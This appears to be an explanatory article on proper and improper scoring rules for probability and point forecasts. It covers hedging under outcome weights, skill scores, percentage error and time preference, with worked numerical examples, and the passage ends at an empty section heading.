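# How Improper Scoring Rules Change the Forecasts People and AI Systems Report

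## Scoring rules, honest forecasts and hedging

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain, into a score once the outcome is known. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasters, experimental economists use them to pay people for stating what they believe, and engineers use them to train statistical models. A rule is *proper* if reporting one's true belief always gives the best expected score, and *improper* if, for at least one belief, a forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something else. Improper rules are easy to write by accident, and many look sensible at first, including rules that count an error more heavily when the outcome turned out to be important.

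Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that verification schemes could lead forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He proposed a score meant to remove that temptation, and it remains the best known proper score.

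### Three scores and a belief of 0.7

If a forecaster reports a probability *p*, the Brier score is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The linear score, also called the absolute error, is the absolute difference between the two. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Score | If the event happens | If it does not | Better |
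|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − *p*)² | *p*² | Lower |
| Linear | 1 − *p* | *p* | Lower |
| Log | ln *p* | ln(1 − *p*) | Higher |

(Brier's own version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. Most later work on yes-or-no events uses the halved form.)

A forecaster doesn't know in advance which column will apply, but can calculate an expected score. If the forecaster believes the event has probability *q*, the expected score is *q* times the score if it happens plus 1 − *q* times the score if it doesn't. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define propriety by comparing expected penalties. If S(*p*, *q*) is the expected penalty for reporting *p* while believing *q*, the rule is proper when S(*q*, *q*) ≤ S(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, and strictly proper when the two sides are equal only at *p* =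 *q*. A rule that gives everyone the same score whatever they report is proper, because an honest report does no worse than any other, but it is not strictly proper and gives forecasters no reason to be honest.

Now take a forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7, and compare four possible reports.

| Report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected linear penalty | Expected log score |
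|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −∞ |

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier and log scores by reporting honestly. Under the linear score, the expected penalty falls steadily from 0.42 to 0.30 as the report moves from the honest 0.7 to 1.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected Brier penalty is *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*, which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term, 0.21 for a belief of 0.7, comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and no choice of report changes it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.01, so the Brier score discourages slight shading, but only weakly. The expected linear penalty is *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. For a belief of 0.7 this is 0.7 −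 0.4*p*, which falls by 0.04 each time the report moves 0.1 closer to 1. Mitchell and Ferro point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that the best report under this rule is 1 for every belief above one half and 0 for every belief below it. At exactly one half, all reports do equally well.

The forecasting website Metaculus uses a fair die to explain propriety in its *Scores FAQ*. The honest forecast for rolling a six is about 17%. Under the linear score, reporting 17% has an expected penalty of 0.28, while reporting 5% has an expected penalty of only 0.20.

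Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give a general test for whether a score rewards honest forecasts. Let S₁(*p*) be the penalty for forecasting *p* if the event happens, and S₀(*p*) the penalty if it does not. For the honest forecast to minimize the expected penalty, the slope of the expected penalty must be zero there, so the ratio of slopes S₀′/S₁′ must equal −*p*/(1 − *p*) at every *p*. The Brier score meets this condition, and so does the log score once its sign is reversed to make it a penalty. The linear score's ratio is always −1, which meets the condition only at *p* = 1/2.

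The same arithmetic applies to training a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower its average penalty (its *loss*) or raise its average *reward*. When that loss or reward is a scoring rule, training pushes the model toward the report that scores best on average. Waghmare and Ziegel note that fitting a model by maximum likelihood, the most common method in statistics, amounts to training on the log score.

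Many scoring rules are proper, so an evaluator still has to choose among them. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares the sensitivity of several. Under the Brier score, a misreport of a given size lowers the expected score by the same amount whatever the forecaster believes. Under the log score, it lowers the expected score more when the belief is near 0 or 1, and a report of 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity. With more than two outcomes, the two scores can also rank forecasters differently. In MacKay's imaginary match between Brazil and Ghana, one player gives Brazil's win, draw and loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second player gets the better log score because they gave a Brazil win a higher probability, but the first gets the better Brier score because they spread the remaining probability more evenly.

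### How a proper score stops being proper

Multiplying a score by a fixed positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change which report is best. The best report may change, however, if the score is multiplied by an amount that depends on the outcome (an outcome weight).

Scores can also become improper in less obvious ways. Meteorologists often convert the Brier score into a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference such as always forecasting the event's usual frequency. If that frequency comes from older data, the reference is a constant and the skill score is proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that forecasters usually take the frequency from the sample being scored, in which case the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample.

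Payment schemes can also distort forecasts. MacKay observes that a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the Brier score, because a bonus paid only above some threshold changes which forecast is best to report, even though the score itself is proper.

Even rounding can make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose a forecaster must choose an interval of probabilities, and the Brier score is calculated from the interval's midpoint. Mitchell and Ferro prove that this score is proper only if the intervals are equally wide. In one of their unequal schemes, one interval runs from 1/8 to 1/4 and the next from 1/4 to 1/2. A belief of 0.27 belongs in the upper interval, but it is closer to the lower interval's midpoint (0.1875) than to the upper one's (0.375), so the forecaster expects a better score from choosing the wrong interval.

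### Hedging

The US Weather Bureau made rain probabilities an official product nationwide in 1965, according to Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. Two years later, Edward Epstein and his student Allan Murphy published a short note on probability forecasts and hedging. They defined hedging as reporting a probability *p* that differs from the forecaster's actual belief, *q*.

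In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe quotes two statements from that note. The first is that a meteorologist should not hedge, because the probabilities "should express his true beliefs". The second, which goes back to a panel discussion reported in 1952, is that a meteorologist working under a particular scoring system "can, and should, be expected to" hedge for the best possible score. Both are plausible, since the first describes what the public needs from a forecast and the second describes what a sensible person does when scored. They conflict only when hedging improves the expected score. Murphy and Epstein therefore required a score whose expected value is best when *p* = *q*, so that wanting a good score and wanting to be honest lead to the same forecast.

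The idea predates the note. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace it at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, who also designed the programming language Lisp, with its first clear statement in 1956.

People still use "hedging" in different senses. Jolliffe (2008) reports in *The impenetrable hedge* that in weather and climate forecasting it can mean any difference between a forecaster's judgement and their forecast, whatever the motive. A narrower sense, reporting something other than one's belief to get a better score, is more useful for judging scoring rules. Both senses have little to do with hedging in finance or betting, which means taking an opposite position to limit losses. The everyday use, in which a "hedged" forecast is a vague one, comes from that financial meaning. Under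 the linear score, hedging in the narrower sense instead makes the forecast more extreme, so someone who believes 70% reports 100%.

*Moderating* a forecast means moving it toward the middle or toward the event's usual frequency. *Sharpening* means moving a probability toward 0 or 1, or narrowing a distribution. MacKay describes both in football prediction tournaments where only first place counts. Players in second or third place near the end have a reason to sharpen, because they won't close the gap by reporting an honest 55% but might if they report 100% and are right. With a few games to go, MacKay was leading and moderated to protect the lead, submitting probabilities much more cautious than the calculated ones.

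*Tilting* is moving probability toward the outcomes that count for more in the score. If errors on hurricane days weigh heavily, a forecaster may overstate the chance of a hurricane every day. For a yes-or-no event, you can't distinguish tilting from moderating or sharpening without seeing how reports differ from beliefs across many beliefs. An upward tilt from 2% to 10% looks like moderating, and one from 70% to 90% looks like sharpening.

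### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Brier's paper includes an early check of calibration on 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell in only half of the cases where the stated probability was 0.80 or more.

The Brier score contains calibration as one of its parts. Group *N* forecasts by the stated probability *p*ₖ, let *N*ₖ be the number in each group and *f*ₖ the frequency of the event there, and let *f* be the frequency overall. The average Brier score is then

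*f*(1 − *f*) − (1/*N*) Σ *N*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)² + (1/*N*) Σ *N*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)².

The last term is the calibration error. The middle term, resolution, is larger when the forecaster separates occasions when the event is likely from those when it is not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, worse than the 0.19 for the actual forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly say the goal of forecasting is to make forecasts as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as calibration allows.

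However, calibration alone doesn't show whether a forecaster is honest. Suppose events that a forecaster puts at 90% happen 70% of the time. The forecaster may believe 90% and be overconfident, or believe 70% and report 90% to improve the score. Both produce the same record, so detecting hedging requires more evidence, such as a separate measure of the forecaster's belief or a comparison of the same forecasters under different scoring rules.

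### Forecasts that are a single number

Many forecasts are single figures rather than probabilities, such as a company's forecast of next year's sales or an agency's forecast of tomorrow's high temperature. The forecaster's belief is a distribution of possible values, which no single figure can fully report, so "honest" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which feature of the distribution to report. That feature might be the mean, the median (the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below), or another quantile, such as the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying under. Murphy, in later work with Harald Daan, called an instruction to report a particular feature a directive.

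*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster scores best. In its simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knows the process forecasts the true mean each day, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The optimist has the lowest relative error, a measure that favors high forecasts because it divides the error by the forecast.

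The statistician's knowledge is sound. Reporting the mean gives the lowest squared error on average, and reporting the median gives the lowest absolute error. In this very lopsided distribution, the median is less than half the mean. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the same knowledge choose the best figure for each score, that forecaster beat both the optimist and the pessimist on every measure. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast must either announce the score beforehand or name the target, such as the mean or the median, and use a score that fits it.

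This also explains how the linear score behaves with probabilities. Absolute error is a sound score for a median, and the median of an outcome coded 0 or 1 is 1 whenever the event is more likely than not. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 1 has correctly reported the median, but was asked for the probability. Similarly, if each unit of under-forecasting is penalized nine times as heavily as a unit of over-forecasting, the best report is the 90% quantile. That report is honest if the forecaster was asked for that quantile, but too high if asked for the median.

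## What importance weights do to the best report

Some errors do more harm than others, so evaluators often multiply the score by a weight. An electricity company may count forecast errors more heavily on very cold days, and a newspaper may review economists' forecasts only after a crash. How the weight changes the best report depends on whether it is based on the question, the outcome or the forecast itself.

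### Question weights

Suppose a forecasting contest counts a question about a war five times as much as one about a film prize. The organizers set this weight before anyone knows the outcome, and it doesn't depend on what anyone forecasts. The weight only multiplies the war question's score by a fixed number, so the best report stays the same and a proper rule remains proper.

A question's weight can depend on anything known in advance, such as the number of people living below a dam or how often the river floods. Weighting gives forecasters more reason to research the war than the film prize, and a simple statistical model that can't fit every case well will fit the heavily weighted cases more closely.

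### Outcome weights

Now suppose the penalty counts *a* times if the event happens and *b* times if it doesn't. Let S₁(*p*) and S₀(*p*) be the unweighted penalties in the two cases. A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected penalty of

*aq* S₁(*p*) + *b*(1 − *q*) S₀(*p*).

Dividing by *aq* + *b*(1 − *q*), which doesn't depend on the report, can't change which report is best. The result is

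*h* S₁(*p*) + (1 − *h*) S₀(*p*), where *h* = *aq* / (*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*)).

This is the ordinary, unweighted expected penalty for someone who believes *h*. If the unweighted rule is strictly proper, that person's best report is *h*, so *h* is also the best report for the forecaster who believes *q* and faces the weights. The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The forecaster's best report is the odds they believe multiplied by *a*/*b*.

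Take a Brier penalty that counts five times when the event happens and once when it doesn't.

| Belief | Best report | Expected weighted penalty if honest | Expected weighted penalty at best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The forecaster multiplies the odds by five both in moving from 0.2 to 0.56, which looks like moderating, and in moving from 0.6 to 0.88, which looks like sharpening. The largest move is from about 0.31 to 0.69, and beliefs of exactly 0 or 1 don't move.

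Tilting the report benefits the forecaster but gives the reader a less accurate forecast. When the forecaster believes the probability is 0.2, tilting cuts the expected weighted penalty by about a third but raises the ordinary Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

The same reasoning covers forecasts of a quantity, where the belief is a density *g*(*y*) over possible values and the weight *w*(*y*) depends on the value that occurs. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that the best report is the density

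*f*(*y*) = *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*) / ∫ *w*(*z*)*g*(*z*) d*z*.

The forecaster multiplies each believed probability by its weight, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Specialists have missed this effect. *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) recounts that Amisano and Giacomini proposed a weighted log score in 2007 for comparing forecasts in a region of interest. Two groups, one of them Gneiting and Ranjan, later pointed out that the score is improper because it favors forecasts that put too much probability in that region.

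A forecast also tilts further when the forecaster is more uncertain. Suppose a forecaster's belief about tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution, and the weight doubles with every degree. The best report is then a normal distribution of the same width, shifted upward by 0.69 times the variance. The shift is 0.7 degrees if the standard deviation is 1 degree, and 6.2 degrees if it is 3. Because long-range forecasts are usually more uncertain, the same weight distorts them far more than short-range ones.

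Only the last step of the derivation used propriety, so under any scoring rule, the best report with outcome weights is the one that would be best for the tilted belief without weights. Under the linear score, for example, the best report without weights is 1 when the belief is above one half. If errors count five times as much when the event happens, that threshold falls to one sixth. Gneiting proved the matching result for single-number forecasts. The best forecast is the median of the tilted distribution under weighted absolute error and its mean under weighted squared error.

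### Weights that depend on the forecast

An evaluator who thinks confident false alarms matter more might multiply the Brier penalty by the stated probability *p*. The penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*³ if it doesn't, and both are zero at *p* = 0. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.147 for reporting 0.7 and no penalty for reporting 0. A forecaster who believes it is 0.1 also does best by reporting 0, so an evaluator can't tell the two apart if both give their best report.

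If the score is weighted by confidence, measured as the forecast's distance from one half, forecasters can also avoid the penalty by reporting *p* = 0.5. Or suppose forecasters predicting a quantity state a mean and a variance, and the evaluator divides the squared error by the stated variance to allow for admitted uncertainty. They can then bring the penalty close to zero by stating an enormous variance.

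Some weights of this kind are less destructive, and Gneiting notes that each one needs its own analysis. Relative error, for example, divides the absolute error by the forecast *x*, which is equivalent to *y* × |1/*x* − 1/*y*|. The second factor is the absolute error between reciprocals, and on its own it makes the median the best report. Multiplying by the outcome *y* shifts the belief toward high values, so the best report becomes the median of that reweighted belief. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, the best report is 2.37 times the true mean under relative error and 0.455 times the true mean under absolute error.

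### The forecaster's dilemma

An outcome weight can also be 1 for some outcomes and 0 for the rest. People in effect apply such a weight when they examine forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines that show this habit, many of them celebrating economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. It also gives the example of the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

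If forecasts are scored only when a disaster happens, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. Under the tilting formula, the best report assigns zero probability to any outcome that won't be scored. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because skilled forecasters who report honestly will tend to look bad in the cases people remember.

Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity *Y* that is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and reports the correct distribution around it. An "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of *Y*, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The researchers scored all three on 10,000 cases, then scored them again using only outcomes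 above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%.

They used absolute error for single-number forecasts. For whole distributions, they used the log score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier penalties for every yes-or-no question of the form "will the value be at most *z*?"

| Forecaster | Absolute error, all cases | Absolute error, top 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% | Log penalty, all cases | Log penalty, top 5% |
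|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases, with about four times the perfect forecaster's absolute error, but it is the best on every measure in the top 5% of cases.

This happens because luck usually accounts for much of a very high outcome. When *Y* is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67. On average, the perfect forecaster's figure is then 1.33 too low, and the extremist's is 1.17 too high. The perfect forecaster made no mistake, since nobody could have predicted such large positive noise.

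The effect therefore depends on how predictable the quantity is. Lerch and colleagues found that when there is little noise, the perfect forecaster wins even among extreme outcomes. For squared error, the model's formulas give a turning point where noise makes up about 61% of the total variance (the table uses two thirds, just above this). The noise share for earthquakes and recessions is probably well above that turning point.

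A forecaster who knew the scoring plan could hedge better than the extremist, who adds 2.5. Taking the correct distribution, deleting everything below 1.64 and rescaling the rest gives a better expected log penalty.

Lerch and colleagues also tested real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. They compared four statistical models, each forecasting one and four quarters ahead. The simplest predicts a variable from its own recent values, with fixed coefficients and a fixed amount of noise. The second lets both drift over time. The other two are fixed and drifting versions of a model that handles growth, inflation, unemployment and an interest rate together.

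Over all quarters, the flexible single-variable model did best for both variables, at both horizons and under both scores. For growth one quarter ahead, its CRPS was 0.292, compared with 0.330 for the simplest model. The researchers then kept only quarters with growth below 0.1% or, separately, inflation above 0.98%, each about a tenth of the data. For growth, the simplest model came first in all four comparisons on these quarters. Its lead was negligible one quarter ahead (0.654 against 0.659) but clearer four quarters ahead (0.870 against 0.970). For inflation, the fixed-coefficient model with all four variables came first in three of four comparisons, though it had been third or worse in every comparison on the full data.

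The restricted scores also made all four models look better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible for any real forecaster. With weighted scores designed to stay proper, the flexible model mostly ranked first again.

The economic results are weaker evidence than the simulation, because a tenth of 106 quarters is only about 11 observations and nobody knows the true distribution of US inflation. Both exercises also rank forecasts that were already fixed, so neither tests whether people exaggerate when they expect others to look at their forecasts only after disasters.

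Selecting cases by the forecast has a different effect from selecting them by the outcome. Lerch and colleagues note that an evaluator can safely examine all the days on which a forecaster gave a high chance of a storm, because if the forecaster is calibrated, storms should occur at the stated rate on those days. This is a sound check of calibration, but if it determined payment, forecasters could avoid scrutiny by never stating a high chance.

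### Skill scores that divide by the baseline's error

Some outcome weights are hard to spot because nobody wrote them down as weights. One comes from dividing a forecaster's error by the error of a baseline forecast on the same occasion. This looks like a fair adjustment for difficulty, since a large baseline error suggests a hard case. The skill score for an individual forecast is then

1 − (*p* − *x*)² / (*c* − *x*)²,

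where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the baseline, such as the event's usual frequency.

With a baseline of 0.2, the divisor is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. An error therefore counts 16 times as much if the event doesn't happen, so forecasters do best to divide the odds they believe by 16 and report the result. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5, or even odds, does best to report odds of 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06. One who believes it is 0.8 does best to report 0.2.

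Under this score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 has an expected skill of −2.32 if they report it honestly and 0.26 if they report 0.06. Repeating the baseline scores 0, so a forecaster who has real evidence that the event is more likely than usual, and reports honestly, would look much worse than one who has no evidence. Only a baseline of exactly one half avoids this distortion. The score pushes reports down when the baseline is below one half and up when it is above.

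Murphy analyzed this score in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), along with a collective version that sums the errors over a set of forecasts before dividing. Both are improper, but he found that the individual score can encourage considerable hedging and the collective score only a modest amount. With 100 forecasts or more, the collective score is nearly strictly proper.

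Adding up the errors helps because each outcome then changes only a small part of the divisor. Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and every other event in the set has a 20% chance. For a belief of 0.5, the best report is about 0.37 in a set of 10 forecasts and 0.49 in a set of 100.

The version of the skill score that Jolliffe and Stephenson accept as proper takes its baseline from older data and divides by the baseline's long-run average error. For a baseline of 0.2, the divisor is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 whatever the outcome, so dividing by it doesn't change the best report. Dividing by the error the baseline actually made can change the best report, because that error depends on the outcome. S. J. Mason claimed in 2004 that the usual Brier skill score is proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson rejected the claim, as did Gneiting and Raftery, who add that skill scores of this form are generally improper even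 when the score they start from is proper.

### Percentage error

Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, so a miss of 10 units counts as 10% if sales were 100 and as 100% if sales were 10. This lets a company compare forecasts for products with very different sales volumes, which helps explain its popularity. In three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007 cited by Gneiting, 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

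Dividing absolute error by the outcome *y* gives it a weight of 1/*y*, so low outcomes count for more. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 10 or 100. A forecast of 100 has an error of 900% if sales are 10 and 0% if they are 100, for an average of 450%. A forecast of 10 has errors of 0% and 90%, for an average of 45%. For positive quantities, a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, but a forecast that is too high can be wrong by any percentage.

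The best report is the median of the tilted distribution, whose density is proportional to *g*(*y*)/*y*. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) points out that this median is never above the ordinary median and can be far below it. The paper describes a variant that also allows for sales of zero. The best report under this variant is even lower, and is often zero when most of the probability lies at zero or low values.

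The distortion is easy to calculate for a lognormal quantity, one whose logarithm is normally distributed. If the logarithm has mean *m* and variance *v*, dividing the density by *y* gives another lognormal whose logarithm has mean *m* − *v*. The median therefore falls from exp(*m*) to exp(*m* − *v*). *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) notes that this new median is the original distribution's mode, or most likely value.

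| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Best report as a share of the median |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 |

For established products with steady sales, the distortion may be too small to notice. For a new product with a median of 100 units and a log standard deviation of 1, the best report is 37 units, and actual sales will exceed it 84% of the time. A company that orders stock from such forecasts would repeatedly run short, even though its forecasters earned excellent scores. Squared percentage error distorts the report more, since it weights squared error by 1/*y*². For the same product, the best report is 22 units, whereas under ordinary squared error it would be the mean, 165.

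Gneiting's simulation is an extreme case of this. The pessimist, who always forecast 0.05, had less than a tenth of the percentage error of the statistician who knew the process generating the prices. The simulated prices come so close to zero that lowering a positive forecast always reduces its expected percentage error, so the best strategy is to forecast as close to zero as the rules permit.

Models fitted to percentage error behave as the formula predicts. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) compares curves fitted to the same data by minimizing percentage error and absolute error. The percentage-error curves lie closer to zero. Where the outcome can be positive or negative, they are almost flat at zero, which keeps the error at about 100% when other predictions could produce larger errors. The gap between the curves narrows when the researchers add a large constant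 to all the outcomes, because this makes the weights 1/*y* nearly equal.

Percentage error is a sound score for the median of the tilted distribution, but it's hard to think of a business that wants that median.

### Payment that arrives sooner

A proper score can become improper because of when forecasters receive it. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study questions that can resolve early for only one of the answers. For example, "Will the two countries be at war before 2030?" resolves at once if war breaks out, but only in 2030 if it doesn't. If forecasters value earlier rewards more, a score paid at resolution counts for more when war breaks out, so their impatience acts as an outcome weight.

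Their worked example is a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. The forecaster gives a probability that she will win the match. Let *q* be the forecaster's belief, let *e* be the probability that Alice wins in game two, and suppose the forecaster values a reward after game two 1 + *r* times as much as the same reward after game three. Under the Brier score, the best report is

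(*q* + *er*) / (1 + *er*).

If each game is a coin toss, *q* is 0.75 and *e* is 0.5. The best report is then 0.76 when *r* is 0.1 and 0.80 when *r* is 0.5. If the question were whether Bob will win, the best report would be too low, because Bob can lose early but can't win early. When an event can either happen early or become impossible early, whether the best report is too high or too low depends on the details.

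The same thing happens when forecasters give a whole distribution for the time of an event. Hoga and Lehmann prove that, under a discounted CRPS, the best report's probability that the event happens by any given date is at least as high as the forecaster's true belief. If an event is equally likely at any time in a period, and a reward loses 63% of its value over that period, the best report gives a 62% chance that the event happens in the first half.

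Hoga and Lehmann tested the idea on Metaculus, which awards reputation points based on the log score soon after a question resolves. They classified 775 questions as having a fixed resolution date and 798 as able to resolve early only if the event happened. They compared each of 202 active forecasters' calibration on the two types, after balancing the topics. For events that occurred 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on those that could resolve early. For events that occurred 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% and 79%, respectively.

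The direction of the shift fits the theory, but its size is harder to explain. By the odds formula, moving from 32.9% to 36.4% requires an outcome weight of about 1.17, and moving from 70% to 79% requires about 1.6. The median forecast had a horizon of only 118 days, so weights this large would require forecasters to be very impatient for reputation points. Hoga and Lehmann suspect instead that their data understate the incentive, since many people value honesty and some may not have noticed the opportunity to gain by misreporting.

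The Metaculus data can't show how much of the gap is hedging, because people may also expect change to come sooner than it does. Hoga and Lehmann argue against this second explanation by pointing to a small set of questions asking whether something will *not* happen, where forecasts were too low instead of too high. But someone who sincerely overestimates the chance of change would also give too low a probability that nothing will change, so the reversal fits both explanations.

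The incentive disappears if every forecaster receives the reward on a date fixed in advance. Impatience then lowers the value of every outcome's score equally, as a weight on the whole question would. Hoga and Lehmann favor this solution for most purposes. However, a reward on a distant date may be too remote to motivate anyone, and fixing the date can't delay informal rewards, such as the admirers a pundit gains immediately after correctly predicting a war.

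### Recovering the belief from the report

A reader who knows the weights can sometimes undo the tilt by dividing the reported probabilities by the weights and rescaling, provided the forecaster has tilted fully. For example, a report of 0.56 has odds of about 1.25. If errors count five times as much when the event happens, dividing those odds by five gives 0.25, which corresponds to an original belief of 0.2.

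A forecaster's beliefs can be fully recovered from a tilted report only if every outcome has a positive weight. Holzmann and Klar show that otherwise the report reveals only the relative probabilities of the outcomes with positive weight. Suppose a score counts only losses above a million dollars. One forecaster gives such losses a 1% chance and another gives them a 40% chance, but they agree on how large the losses would be if they occurred. Both do best with the same report, so no calculation can recover from it the probability of such losses, which is the figure a bank most needs.

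Different beliefs must also lead to different reports under the underlying score. A report of 1 under the linear score could come from almost any belief above the cutoff, and a report of 0 tells us nothing about the forecaster's belief if the Brier penalty is multiplied by the stated probability.

A single number usually doesn't contain enough information either, as Holzmann and Klar point out. If forecasts are scored by percentage error, a sales forecast of 37 could come from someone with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 1, from someone with a median of 47.5 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, or from someone certain of selling 37. A reader can tell which only by knowing or assuming how uncertain the forecaster was.

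Rounding makes it hard to infer a forecaster's belief from their report when the weights are very unequal. Under the individual skill score with a baseline of 0.2, a report rounded to 1% could come from any belief between about 7% and 20%.

The reader also has to know the weights the forecaster faced. Published weights are easy to look up, but a discount rate is private and may differ from person to person. Hoga and Lehmann give this as a reason why correcting forecasts afterwards and raising later payments are not simple remedies.

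Finally, dividing by the weights recovers the forecaster's belief only if the forecaster responded to the weights in full. If someone ignored the weights and honestly reported 0.56, the division would introduce an error by changing the forecast to 0.2. It would also give the wrong figure for someone who adjusted only halfway.

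## Weighted scores that keep honest reports optimal, and their limits

scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules*, a guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1971 that a scoring rule should encourage people to "work hardest at what the questioner most wants to know". An outcome weight may do this, but it also gives forecasters a reason to tilt. A question weight doesn't, because the evaluator fixes it in advance. Several weighted scores stay proper by breaking a forecast into yes-or-no questions and weighting those.

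### Weighting thresholds

A forecast of a river's height answers many yes-or-no questions at once, such as whether the river will rise above 3 metres, or above 4. The CRPS adds up the Brier penalties for all of them. The threshold-weighted CRPS first multiplies each penalty by a weight *w*(*z*) for its threshold *z*:

∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² *w*(*z*) d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most *z*, *y* is the value that occurs, and **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The weight depends only on the threshold, so it is the same whatever value occurs. The honest probability minimizes the expected Brier penalty at every threshold, so the honest distribution minimizes the expected total.

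Suppose a forecaster believes that a river has a 60% chance of staying low, a 30% chance of running high and a 10% chance of flooding. Two thresholds separate these outcomes, one between low and high and one between high and flood. An evaluator who cares about floods could multiply the whole penalty by five if a flood happens, or multiply only the penalty at the flood threshold by five, whether or not a flood happens.

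| Report (low, high, flood) | Expected penalty, whole score × 5 after a flood | Expected penalty, flood threshold × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% (honest) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 43%, 21%, 36% (tilted) | 0.66 | 1.05 |

A forecaster scored with the outcome weight does best by more than tripling the chance of a flood they report, but the same exaggeration raises their expected penalty by half under the threshold weight.

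According to scoringrules, if the weight is 1 above some level *t* and 0 below it, an evaluator can get the same score by replacing every value below *t* with *t*, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. An honest forecast is still honest after this change, so the score is still proper. The same method works with any proper score, and with forecasts of several quantities at once. Weather researchers now use threshold-weighted scores to train models as well as to judge forecasts.

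### Conditional and censored scores

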